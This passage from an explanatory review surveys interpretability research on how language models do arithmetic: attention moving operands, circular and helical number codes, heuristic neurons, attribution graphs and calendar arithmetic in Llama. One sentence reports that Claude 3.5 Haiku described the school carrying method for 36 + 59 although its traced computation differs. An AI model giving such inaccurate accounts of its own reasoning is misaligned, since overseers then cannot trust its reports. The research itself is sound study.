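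Some evidence points toward a shared code for written and recalled numbers. Levy and Geva's digit probes, fitted only on numerals, also worked to some degree on number words, and Feucht and colleagues found base-10 circles for months. Heinzerling and Inui propose shared "small" and "large" directions, which would be a further link, but they leave open whether these directions exist and whether they apply to numbers in general. The evidence from number words and months is also limited because words like "seven" and "August" are much more closely tied to their numbers than "uranium" is to 92.

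A direct test of whether the model uses the same code for written and recalled numbers would fit a probe for the final digit on written numbers and apply it at the names of elements. If the code is the same, the probe should output 2 at "uranium" (atomic number 92) and 9 at "gold" (79). A researcher could then rotate the state at "uranium" by 36° on the circle that represents the final digit, which should change the answer to the original question from 168 to 169.

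## How attention brings the operands together

Once a model has fetched 92 at "uranium" and 76 at "Euler", attention has to bring the two numbers to one position before an MLP can add them. That position could be "Euler" or the last one, where the model predicts the answer. For short sums written in digits, the evidence favors the last position.

### The route to the last position

Stolfo and colleagues gave the first causal account of this route. They worked mainly with GPT-J, which has 28 layers, and repeated the experiments on Pythia 2.8B, LLaMA 7B and Goat, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned for arithmetic. Each prompt gave two solved examples, then asked a question like "How much is 25 plus 7?" For each of the four basic operations, they made pairs of prompts that differed only in the operands. They copied the output of a single attention or MLP block at one position from one run into the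 other and measured the indirect effect.

In GPT-J, the largest effects came from these blocks:

- the first layer's MLP, at the operands themselves
- attention in layers 11 to 18, at the last position
- the MLPs around layer 20, at the last position

This order suggests that attention copies the operands to the end of the prompt, where later MLPs combine them. But a block could also have a large effect because it carries the finished answer. To separate these cases, Stolfo and colleagues used pairs with the same answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. If a block carries only the answer, 32, swapping its output should change nothing. If it carries operands, the swap leaves the model with a mixture of old and new numbers, which should disturb the answer. For such pairs, the formula for the indirect effect simplifies to

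$$IE = \frac{(x-1)^2}{2x}, \qquad x = \frac{P^*(r)}{P(r)}$$

where $P(r)$ and $P^*(r)$ are the answer's probabilities before and after the swap. The effect is 0 if the probability stays the same and 0.25 if it halves.

The attention effects varied across layers much as before, peaking at layer 13. The late MLPs (those in the second half of the layers, at the last position) lost most of their influence. The table gives their share of the total effect of all MLPs, with each effect counted as $\log(IE + 1)$.

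| Prompt pairs | GPT-J | Pythia 2.8B | LLaMA 7B | Goat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different answers | 40.2% | 43.2% | 36.1% | 33.5% |
| Same answer | 4.4% | 5.8% | 7.5% | 7.4% |

Attention mostly carries operands, and the late MLPs mostly carry results. Attention also brings the operator to the last position, along with the 6 in "six months after August" and rules that a model infers from examples. When GPT-J only had to recall a fact, such as which country has Paris as its capital, the late MLPs' share was 4.2%, and the early MLPs at the subject's name mattered most.

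Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, found a similar route in the larger GPT-NeoX-20B. They swapped attention outputs at the last position between prompts that differed in one operand or in the operator, and concluded that attention in layers 12 to 19 brings in information about the operands and operator. But when they applied the logit lens after each attention block, usually only one operand ever appeared as the top token. They suggest the model treats one number as the input to a function that the other number helps to define. A simpler explanation is that the logit lens failed to detect the other operand, since a state can hold a number in a form that doesn't decode to a token.

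### Two layers can be enough

In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) asked how little communication between positions a model needs. They mainly tested Llama-3-8B on sums of three numbers from 0 to 100, such as "42 + 20 + 15 =". The model gets 99.4% of these right. It has 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31.

They used two methods to restrict communication. Context-aware mean ablation replaces the state at position $t$ after the first $L$ layers with an average:

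$$\tilde{h}_t^{(L)} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,h_t^{(L)} \mid \text{token at } t\,\big]$$

The average is over prompts of the same form that have the same token at position $t$ but random numbers elsewhere. At "20", the new state still contains the number 20 and its role as the second number in a sum, but nothing about the 42 before it. The other method, attention-based peeking, blocks chosen connections by setting their attention scores to $-\infty$, which makes their weights 0. It never blocks access to the marker at the start of the text, because the model fails without it.

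Mamidanna and colleagues applied these restrictions in three steps:

1. They averaged the states over more and more of the early layers. Performance stayed high up to and including layer 14, and collapsed when they included layer 15.
2. From layer 15 on, they let only the last position read other positions. This caused no loss.
3. They reduced the number of layers in which the last position could read the others. Layers 15 and 16 were enough.

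They measured the restricted network's faithfulness, the share of the full model's correct answers that it also gets right. They then applied the same restrictions to other tasks and to Llama-3.1-8B.

| Task | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| A + B + C | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| A + B − C | 94.4% | 97.4% |
| A − B + C | 31.2% | 96.7% |
| A − B − C | 99.5% | 98.3% |
| A + B | 85.4% | 77.1% |
| A − B | 98.7% | 88.9% |
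| A × B | 71.0% | 50.3% |
| A ÷ B | 88.7% | 77.9% |

The 31.2% is hard to interpret because the full Llama-3-8B gets only 29.6% of those problems right. The losses on multiplication are more informative because they suggest that multiplication needs some communication that the restrictions remove. Changing the A + B prompt to "The sum of A and B is" raised faithfulness in Llama-3-8B to 100%.

These scores show that two layers of transfer can be enough, but the full model might normally use others. Mamidanna and colleagues therefore also tested the full Llama-3-8B, blocking attention from the last position to the rest of the question one layer at a time. Blocking layer 15 caused a large drop on every task, and blocking layer 16 did so on all but two. Few of the 64 heads in these two layers are needed, since the restricted network still got 95.5% of the three-number sums right without 59 of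 them. Of the remaining heads, one in layer 16 attends to the first operand, and two in layer 15 attend to the second and third.

GPT-J and Pythia needed longer transfers, of eight and seven layers respectively, and even then their restricted networks kept only 65% and 62% of the correct sums. GPT-J's transfer starts at layer 9, which roughly matches the layers Stolfo and colleagues identified.

The restricted network gets almost every three-number sum right without computing a partial sum at "B". A model that processes the prompt from left to right could compute A + B there and add only C at the end. The restricted network can't, because averaging removes A from the state at "B" and the later restrictions prevent "B" from reading it. The full model could still compute A + B at "B", but this partial sum would be redundant.

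A partial result can also form at the last position, after the operands arrive. Yugeswardeenoo, Nukala and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models*, gave Llama 3.2-3B problems such as "2 + 3 * 3 =". In 63.6% of the 4,401 problems it solved, the intermediate result (here 9) was the top logit-lens token at some layer from 16 on. Some of these results could be copied operands, because the operands ran from 1 to 9 and a product such as 3 * 1 equals one of its operands. Models can also use spare positions in the prompt. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports that when a model adds numbers from two recalled facts, both numbers are often readable at filler tokens.

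### Rough rules for fetching a number

We can know that a head reads the first operand without knowing what it copies. A head in Llama-3.1-8B can write along 128 directions at once, and several heads can jointly perform one function. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a replacement for each attention layer that is easier to analyze. Each replacement has about 32,000 units, each of which can write along only one direction. At most 128 units are active at any position, and training adjusts them to make their combined output match the original layer's.

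For the prompt "36+62=", six of these units bring the operands to the last position. Each responds to a rough property of one number:

| Operand | Layer | What the three units respond to |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | 16 | 27 to 43; last digit 4, 5 or 6; last digit 6, 7 or 8 |
| 62 | 15 | 38 to 63; 55 to 99; last digit 2 |

The units identify a number only in combination. For the first operand, only a last digit of 6 fits both digit rules, and 36 is the only number from 27 to 43 that ends in 6. For the second operand, the two ranges overlap from 55 to 63, where only 62 ends in 2. This combination of approximate size and exact digit resembles the number codes that probes find. The layers also match those of the Llama-3-8B heads, which fetch the first operand in layer 16 and the second in layer 15.

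The information that attention delivers already depends on the operation, because some units follow different rules for different operations. The unit for a last digit of 2 responds in addition when the second operand ends in 2, in subtraction when the smaller number ends in 2, and in division only when the second operand is exactly 2. Another unit is active only in multiplication and division, for 7, 11 and their multiples.

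The substitute layers don't reproduce the originals perfectly, so they may miss some of the information that attention carries. Six rules single out 36 and 62, but the model may not need all six and may use others.

### What attention patterns leave out

Tracing this route requires knowing how much each position contributes to a head's output. An attention weight gives only the proportion in which the head mixes in the vector it takes from a position, so plotting the weights isn't enough. *Contribution Weights* (2026) shows that the contribution also depends on that vector's length and direction. Suppose a head puts a weight of 0.9 on the start marker and 0.1 on "uranium", and the vectors it takes from them have lengths 0.1 and 5. The start marker then contributes a vector of length 0.09, and "uranium" one of length 0.5.

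Mamidanna and colleagues found a case in which the attention pattern is uninformative. Two heads, in layers 26 and 28, attended mostly to the start marker, yet their outputs consistently decoded to the correct answer. The start marker comes before the question, so its state is the same for every prompt and can't contain the answer.

A head can attend to exactly the right word without the model depending on that head, so attention patterns alone don't show which heads matter. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, tested this with prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the park, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". In Pythia 1B, ablating the five heads that attended most selectively to the correct name raised accuracy by 7 percentage points, while ablating heads that attend to the previous token lowered it by 82 points. In OLMoE 1B-7B, ablating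 the name-reading heads lowered accuracy by 18 points, compared with about half a point for random heads in the same layers.

### Where the short route fails

The two-layer route in Llama-3-8B depends heavily on how the prompt presents the numbers. The full model almost always solves problems like "John has 42 cookies. Jane has 20 cookies. Together they have", but the restricted network keeps only 0.5% of the full model's correct answers. For a short Python program that sets `a = 42; b = 20` and prints `a + b`, it keeps 0.1%. These prompts must need earlier positions to exchange information about the operands, or the last position to read them in other layers. In the Python program, for example, the model may fetch the value of `a` at the `a` in the print statement.

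These experiments mostly used models that read and write each number as a single token, but Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 work digit by digit. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) argues that digit-by-digit tokenization makes arithmetic a fundamentally different task, and places the arrival of the operands at around layer 28. Stolfo and colleagues had to restrict their LLaMA tests to single-digit answers because LLaMA also splits numbers into digits.

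### Operands behind a variable name

Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026), in *Assign and Add*, built a transformer small enough to show in detail how a model can look up an operand before adding it. It has two layers with one attention head each, and only the second layer has an MLP. They trained it on problems such as "c = 1, f = 17, a = 42, f + 19 = ?", with 12 possible variables. Sums wrap around after 58, so 42 + 19 gives 2. Either operand can be a number or a variable. (The actual input omits the equals signs in the assignments and puts the plus sign before the operands.)

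For f + 19, the trained network works as follows:

1. In layer 1, each assigned number reads the variable just before it, so the state at "17" now also contains a label for f. The final "=" reads the two operands, so its state contains the same label and the number 19.
2. In layer 2, the attention score is high where labels match, so "=" attends to "17" as well as to the written 19, and copies both numbers.
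3. The MLP receives the sum of the two copied vectors and computes 36.

The first two steps form a modified induction head. An ordinary induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it, so after "f 17 … f" it would output 17. Here the network passes the 17 to the MLP instead.

The MLP receives nearly the same vector whether the problem is f + 19 or 17 + 19, so the same addition module handles both. Exoo and colleagues tested this module without any variable lookup by feeding it the vectors for every pair of numbers. It added all but two of the 3,481 pairs correctly (99.94%).

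If lookup and addition are separate parts, the network should handle combinations it has never seen. To test this, Exoo and colleagues removed about 30% of the number pairs from training in every form, so if 1 + 3 was missing, c + 3 with c = 1 was missing too. The network got 99.4% of the problems with removed pairs right. They also kept certain variables out of one of the two operand slots during training, and the network got 99.6% right when those variables appeared in that slot.

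The order of learning also suggests that separate parts of the network look up values and add them. The network learned to add written numbers within about 5,000 training steps, while it still failed on most problems with variables. Its accuracy on those problems rose sharply between steps 5,300 and 5,400, when the label matching began to work. For thousands of steps afterwards, it still failed when the variable b appeared in a slot it had never occupied during training. The addition module already worked, but the attention from "=" to b was too weak to retrieve b's value.

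This is a toy network, but a pretrained model also seems to separate fetching a variable's value from calculating with it. In *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata*, Davies, Nadeau and colleagues (2023) gave LLaMA-13B prompts that assign values to x and y and then ask for their sum or difference. They searched the model's 1,640 attention heads and MLPs for a small set whose outputs could be swapped for those from another prompt with predictable effects. If the other prompt had a different x, the answer should change to match that prompt, but if it had a different operation, the answer should stay the same.

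The search found nine heads, in layers 11 to 19, and one MLP. On new problems, the swaps worked as intended in 84% of cases for the first condition and 82% for the second. They worked about as well for multiplication, which the search did not include. When Davies and colleagues dropped the second condition, the search selected only late MLPs, which probably carry the finished answer. The test was small, with 90 held-out examples, and scored only the first digit of each answer.

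In the uranium question, the model must retrieve the operands from its weights instead of from an earlier assignment. It should have enough layers to do this. If atomic numbers behave like the facts that Hochman and colleagues tested in Llama 3.1 8B, 92 would be ready by about layer 5, some ten layers before the heads in layers 15 and 16 read it. But the failures on word problems mean we can't assume those two layers also transfer the operands for a question in this form.

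## How MLP layers turn two numbers into a third

If a model stored 92 and 76 only as distances along one direction, attention could bring both to the last position and the residual stream would then hold 168, because adding two vectors that point the same way adds their lengths. Remainders on a circle are harder to add. For 36 + 59, the period-10 circle has 36 at 216° and 59 at 324°. The last digit of the answer lies at the sum of these angles, 540°, which is the same as 180° and means 5. But the residual stream holds the coordinates of the two points, not their angles. Adding the coordinates gives (0, −1.18), which is at 270°, halfway between the two original angles. Reaching 180° requires a nonlinear operation.

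### Adding angles

On a circle with period $T$, the number $a$ has the angle $\alpha = 2\pi a/T$ and $b$ has $\beta = 2\pi b/T$. The angle for $a+b$ is $2\pi(a+b)/T = \alpha + \beta$, so adding $b$ means rotating the point for $a$ by $\beta$. This rotation moves $(1, 0)$ to $(\cos\beta, \sin\beta)$ and $(0, 1)$ to $(-\sin\beta, \cos\beta)$. The point for $a$ is $\cos\alpha$ times the first plus $\sin\alpha$ times the second, so the rotated point has the coordinates

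$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta$$

In the example, 36 is at (−0.81, −0.59) and 59 is at (0.81, −0.59). The first formula gives −0.65 − 0.35 = −1, and the second gives −0.48 + 0.48 = 0. The point (−1, 0) is at 180°, so the last digit is 5. On the period-100 circle, the same method adds 129.6° and 212.4° to get 342°, the angle for 95.

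Every term multiplies a coordinate of one number by a coordinate of the other. An MLP can't multiply exactly, but it can approximate a product because $xy = \frac{1}{4}\left[(x+y)^2 - (x-y)^2\right]$, and neurons with a curved response can approximate the squares.

Researchers first found the method in tiny networks trained on modular addition, where sums wrap around at a fixed number, as hours do on a clock. Ziming Liu and colleagues found in 2022 that one-layer transformers generalized to new problems when they learned to arrange the numbers in circles. Neel Nanda and colleagues described the trigonometric method in such models in 2023, and Ziqian Zhong and colleagues later named it "Clock". They also found another method in some networks, "Pizza", which starts from the halfway angle (270° in the example) and must then double it.

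### The helix in GPT-J

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) looked for the Clock method in general-purpose language models in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They tested the models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%. They mostly analyzed GPT-J because its MLPs are simpler.

They first modeled the state at a written number $a$ as

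$$h_a = C\,B(a)^T, \qquad B(a) = \left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{2},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{100},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{100}\right]$$

$B(a)$ lists nine values: the number $a$ itself, plus a cosine and a sine for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The matrix $C$, fitted to the model's states, maps each value to a direction in the residual stream. With only one period, the points would form a helix, circling around a line as $a$ increases.

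To test the fit, they ran the model with a wrong first number, replaced that number's state with the helix's approximation of the state for the right one, and measured how much the logit of the right answer rose. At the best layer it rose by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they patched in the real state. The helix's nine values therefore kept 86% of the effect of a 4,096-dimensional vector. Using the nine directions along which the states vary most raised the logit by only 6.13. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no relevant effect, so the formula isn't flexible enough to fit any data.

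Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that models use circles because a line would have to be extremely precise. They fitted a line to GPT-J's number states with an $R^2$ of 0.997 and added along it. Adding this way gave the right answer for less than 20% of the sums below 100, while GPT-J gets more than 80% right.

They then looked for the components at the last position that do the work. GPT-J has 448 attention heads, and patching just 20 of them restored 83.9% of the effect of patching all 448. Of the 28 MLPs, 11 were enough for 95%. The work divides roughly like this:

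| Components | Layers | Role |
|---|---|---|
| 11 heads | mostly 9–14 | copy the helices for a and b to the last position |
| MLPs | 14–18 | build the helix for a + b |
| 4 heads | 15–18 | carry all three helices, and may help to build the sum |
| MLPs | 19–27 | turn the helix for a + b into logits |
| 5 heads | mostly 24–26 | pass the helix for a + b on to the output |

In GPT-J, the outputs of MLPs 14 to 18 increasingly resemble the helix for the answer and affect the result mostly through later layers. From layer 19 on, the MLPs act on the logits more directly. When all MLP neurons except 4,587 (about 1%) are held at their averages, the model still solves 80% of the problems. The inputs to those 4,587 neurons rise and fall with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, and they show the same split, following a and b in the earlier layers and a + b in the later ones. Replacing these inputs with fitted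 waves kept about 75% of the performance.

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the MLPs use the trigonometric identities, but they could not isolate that calculation, including the multiplication it requires, in the model. The helix for a + b doesn't show that the MLPs use the identities, because any method that writes the answer in the model's usual number code would produce the same helix. The evidence is also weaker for Llama 3.1 8B, which they think may use additional methods. For some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, the helix preserved less of the relevant information than the nine directions of greatest variation did.

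Of GPT-J's wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high. The low answers were no more common when the last digits added up to more than ten, which is evidence against forgotten carries as the cause. Kantamneni and Tegmark attribute the errors to the last step, from the helix to the logits. The final logits peak every 10 numbers, so 85 and 105 also score well when the answer is 95, and a general tilt toward smaller numbers favors 85.

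### Many narrow rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) describe the same MLPs very differently in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They studied all four basic operations in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models, and concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics", a large set of simple rules that each narrow down the answer.

In Llama 3 8B, 200 neurons per layer in the second half of the network, about 1.5% of each layer's neurons, were enough to preserve most of the model's arithmetic performance. One of these neurons, in layer 24, responds to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, such as 226 − 68 = 158, and raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to a remainder, a pattern of digits or two equal operands. Neurons that depend on only one operand often write information for later layers instead of promoting an answer.

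Several neurons can together identify an answer that none of them identifies alone. Suppose that for 36 + 59, one neuron adds 2 to the logits of numbers from 90 to 99, another adds 2 to the logits of numbers ending in 5, and a third adds 1 to the logits of odd numbers. Then the logit of the correct answer, 95, rises by 5, while the logits of 85 and 97 rise by 3 and the logit of 94 rises by 2.

Nikankin and colleagues labeled a neuron with a rule if the problems that most activated it overlapped by more than 60% with the problems the rule would select. This labeled 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation. They drew up the list of rules by looking at activation patterns, and acknowledge that such a list reflects what people find easy to recognize.

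They also did two ablation experiments:

- Removing all neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the problems it applies to by 29 points on average, from 95%. Problems outside the rule suffered less.
- Removing neurons from several rules that apply to the same problem did much more damage. In Pythia-6.9B, 25 neurons per layer were enough to bring accuracy close to zero, while removing random neurons from the important set did far less harm.

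For most of the rules, the model can therefore lose that one alone and still often answer correctly, but it depends on the rules collectively. The second result held at every tested stage of training, so the rules don't seem to replace an earlier method.

Llama 3 8B had more applicable neurons on average for the problems it got wrong than for those it got right, so a shortage of rules doesn't explain its errors. However, the neurons' combined push toward the correct answer was slightly weaker on the problems it got wrong.

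### Whether symbols, words and code share neurons

If each neuron's rule depended on the prompt's format as well as the numbers, it would be of little use for a question about uranium and Euler. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave three Llama 3 models the same calculations as written sums, word problems and Python code in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*. They ranked the neurons separately for each format and kept those that appeared in all three lists.

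In Llama 3 8B, the overlap was greatest among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer. Keeping the shared neurons from longer lists (100 to 500 per layer) and replacing all other late-layer neurons with their averages preserved almost all of the performance on addition and subtraction. Removing the shared neurons quickly degraded performance, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

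Naganna and colleagues then took arithmetic problems that the model solved as code or as a word problem but failed as a written sum. They copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions, and 80–85% of the failed multiplications. They conclude that the formats use the same circuit and that the failures come from the circuit's state.

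The repair rate is weaker evidence than it looks, because the successful run had solved the same sum and the copied activations may have contained the answer. Consistent with this, nearly 80% of the shared addition neurons' labels for written sums describe the result rather than the operands. The labels also changed between formats, and only 53.9% of these neurons kept the same type of rule in all three. For the other operations, the proportion was 20–25%.

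The removal experiments don't have this weakness, and they suggest that the late layers reuse many of the same neurons. If so, the formats may differ mainly in how the operands reach the last position, which would help explain why Mamidanna and colleagues' two-layer attention route failed on word problems and Python. But all the operands in these tests were written in the prompt, so the tests don't show whether recalled numbers reach the same neurons.

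### Tracing 36 + 59

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic have traced addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, using attribution graphs. An attribution graph is a diagram of which internal components influenced one output on one prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build one as follows:

1. They train a substitute for the MLPs, a cross-layer transcoder, made of units called features. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Training keeps most features inactive at any time, which makes the active ones easier to interpret. The version for Haiku has 30 million.
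2. They run the prompt with the original model's attention patterns held fixed, and add an error term for whatever the features fail to reproduce.
3. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one. The contribution of feature $s$ to feature $t$ is $A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$, where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection. A feature's total input is the sum of these contributions.
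4. They remove the parts with little influence on the output, then group and label the remaining features by hand.

The graph describes the substitute model, so the researchers test it by changing features in the original model. The graph also leaves out how the model computed its attention patterns. In the companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) estimate that the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applied the method to GPT-2 Small on prompts like "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", for which earlier work had identified neurons that favor later years. The features it found also favored large years, but some did so almost regardless of the starting year.

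For 36 + 59, Haiku's graph has two main paths:

- The approximate path combines features for the rough size of each number. They activate a feature for "something near 36 plus something near 60", which activates features for a sum near 92.
- The last-digit path combines "ends in 6" and "ends in 9". They activate a feature for that pair of digits, which activates features for a sum that ends in 5.

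Together these leave 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. Ameisen and colleagues also describe a path of intermediate precision. When asked how it got the answer, Haiku described the school method of carrying the 1, which doesn't match the graph.

The features in the middle of each path work like entries in an addition table, and Ameisen and colleagues prove that the model needs some such step. A feature's input is a sum of contributions from the two operands. If $f(a, b)$ is this input, measured from the feature's threshold, then

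$$f(1,4) + f(2,3) = f(1,3) + f(2,4)$$

because both sides contain the same four contributions. A feature for "the sum is 5" has to be active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, which makes the left side positive. At least one term on the right must then be positive too, so the feature would also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The model can't get from separate operands to their sum in one step. The Clock method runs into the same obstacle, in the form of products that simple addition can't supply.

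Interventions in the original model largely confirmed the two paths. Reversing the sign of the "ends in 6" features disrupted the last-digit path but left the estimate of 92 mostly intact. Haiku answered 98, as we would expect if it stayed in the 90s and added 9 to 9 for the last digit. But reversing "ends in 9" gave 91, where 6 + 6 would suggest 92, so the 8 in 98 may be partly a coincidence.

### Addition where no sum is written

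The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 is also active in ordinary documents. Lindsey and colleagues found it in a table of astronomical measurements, where a period starts at minute 6 and earlier periods lasted 38 to 39 minutes, so the model predicts an end at minute 45. They also found it in a cost table that goes from $26,880 to $35,820. They describe this step as adding $8,970, which would give $35,850. The thousands still fit the pattern of adding a 6 and a 9, since 26 plus about 9 is 35.

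The most relevant case for unstated values is an academic citation that gives the journal *Polymer*, volume 36, and then the year 1995, which equals 1959 + 36. The volume number is in the text but 1959 is not, so the model must supply it from what it has learned about the journal.

The graph has one group of features for journals founded around 1960 and another for journals founded in a year ending in 0, but none for 1959. The model therefore recalled the founding year, 1960, split into a rough size and a last digit like the operands in 36 + 59. Lindsey and colleagues label the addition feature by the year before the founding, which ends in 9. The model presumably accounts for the difference of one in the connections between the founding-year features and the addition feature, without first representing 1959.

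Replacing the 6-and-9 feature with the one for 9 and 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence that the model uses the addition feature here and doesn't just recall the year from a memorized citation. The swap left the founding year unchanged, so it doesn't test whether the model uses that recalled value. A researcher could test this by swapping in the features of a journal founded in 1970, which should move the answer to 2005.

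In both the citation and the uranium question, the addition uses a number from the model's memory. The citation is easier in one respect, since the model has to recall only one operand. Lindsey and colleagues also do not explain how the model determines that such a text calls for addition and what to add.

### Whether circles and rules conflict

For addition, the two accounts are mostly compatible. Suppose a neuron's input is $\cos(36° \times (s - 5))$, where $s$ is the sum. The input is 1 if $s$ ends in 5, 0.81 if it ends in 4 or 6, and lower for other digits. If the neuron responds only to inputs above 0.9, it applies the rule "the sum ends in 5". The slow period-100 wave and the linear part of the helix can similarly produce rules about ranges. Both research groups studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so they may partly be describing the same neurons.

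Ameisen and colleagues compare the accounts and regard their own features as essentially high- and low-precision versions of the Clock method. They note that waves describe some features poorly, such as those for numbers that begin with 95. Nikankin and colleagues consider the circular account only a partial view, and it is less complete for other operations. In Llama 3 8B, about 45% of the important neurons for each operation were specific to that operation, and the helix did poorly on some tasks beyond addition and subtraction.

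A mixture of exact digits and approximate size also fits a model that works digit by digit. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, had Qwen3-4B add three ten-digit numbers. Its final-layer states formed a cluster for each output digit, and each cluster split further according to the carry. They propose that the model estimates the carry as a continuous quantity,

$$\Phi = \sum_{j \ge 1} \frac{r_j}{10^j}$$

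where $r_j$ is the sum of the digits in the $j$-th column to the right, and then rounds it down. For the hundreds digit of 123 + 392 + 136, the columns to the right add up to 14 and 11. $\Phi$ is therefore 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, the carry is 1, and the digit is 5 + 1 = 6. An error of 0.05 in the estimate would do no harm here, but at 1.98 it could turn a carry of 1 into a 2. This would explain why wrong digits are often off by one.

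The accounts differ on how the model combines the operands. If the MLPs multiply coordinates, their neurons should respond in smooth waves across all pairs of numbers. If they use an addition table, there should be separate units for pairs such as 6 and 9. Haiku's features look like a table, but the training that produced them rewards having few features active at once, which favors features that respond to narrow sets of inputs. GPT-J's neurons follow waves without that sparsity pressure, but no one has identified the products of the coordinates. The two models may also work differently.

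It is also uncertain how much attention contributes. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) reports that MLPs mainly approximate the size of the answer, while attention mainly works out remainders, such as whether the answer is even. In GPT-J, however, only the four mixed heads could have contributed to the sum. The difference might arise because the 2024 study mainly examined models fine-tuned on arithmetic. These questions would be easier to settle with a smaller set of components, and in Llama, researchers have found 28 neurons that take part in addition.

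## How Llama adds six months to August

The 28 neurons are in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B. Feucht and colleagues found them by studying questions such as "What month is six months after August?", which contains neither an 8 nor a 14. A model could get to February in two ways. It could place the twelve months on a circle, 30° apart, and rotate. August is at 240°, and adding 180° for six months gives 420°, which is the same as 60°, or February. This is addition modulo 12, and it never produces a 14. Or the model could convert August to 8, add 6 to get 14, and convert 14 to February. Llama does represent the months on a circle, but it seems to use the second method.

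### The circle of months

Engels, Michaud and colleagues described such circles in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024). They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rebuild each internal state from a few directions out of a large learned set. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, they found some groups of similar directions that place the weekdays or the months around a circle in calendar order.

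They then tested whether Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles to answer prompts like "Let's do some calendar math. Four months from January is". At the starting month's position in the prompt, they moved the state's point on the circle to another month's point and set the rest of the state to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as strongly as replacing the entire state with the other month's. For weekday questions, they also found a circle for the answer in layer 25 of Mistral, at the last position, and suggested that the model might compute the answer with the Clock or Pizza method.

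The intervention shows that later layers use the circle to get the month the question starts from. But it would have the same result if those layers read "August" off the circle and converted it to 8, so it can't show that the model rotates anything.

It is also doubtful that the points between two days on the circle represent anything. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" shifts the state for Monday toward Sunday, as if the circle represented time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this in Llama-3.1-8B. Times of day moved the state by at most 6.3°, about as far as irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" did, while neighboring days are 44° to 60° apart. When they moved a state around the circle at layer 2, the model's output barely changed near each day and changed quickly between days. They conclude that the model has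 seven separate states that happen to lie on a circle. A model could still rotate from one state to another, so this result doesn't settle which method it uses.

### Errors when the calendar wraps around

Feucht and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B questions about months, weekdays and hours on a 24-hour clock, with offsets of up to two full cycles. They also gave it ordinary sums of two numbers from 1 to 100, and it got 97% of these sums right.

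| Task | Offsets within one cycle | Offsets in the second cycle | No wrapping needed | Wrapping needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 82% | 49% | 100% | 55% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 51% | 95% | 65% |
| Hours | 97% | 45% | 100% | 61% |

(The last two columns cover all offsets. "Wrapping" means passing the end of the cycle, as in three months after November.)

If the model rotated along a circle, adding four months to November should be no harder than adding four to January. The drop in accuracy suggests that the model treats the circle as having a beginning and an end, like a list of numbers. But the size of the drop depends on the test. In Haim and McNamee (2026), *Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, the same model got 95% of 144 month questions right, with the "calendar math" prompt and only month names counted as possible answers. Of those questions,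 78 require wrapping past December, so it must have got at least about 90% of these right. The errors alone are therefore weak evidence against rotation.

### The inputs meet in layer 18

To find out when the model combines the month with the offset, Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS), which looks for a subspace where swapping values between prompts has a predictable effect. For example, replacing the starting month in "two months after April" with the one from "six months after October" should give December. They searched the last position at every layer, both before and after the MLP, separately for each task. For months and weekdays, an eight-dimensional subspace of the 4,096-dimensional state was enough. The table shows how often swaps in layer 18 worked on new pairs of prompts.

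| Task | Starting value, before the MLP | Offset, before the MLP | Answer, after the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93% | 98% | 85% |
| Weekdays | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| Hours | 94% | 96% | 94% |
| Addition | 62% | 64% | 97% |

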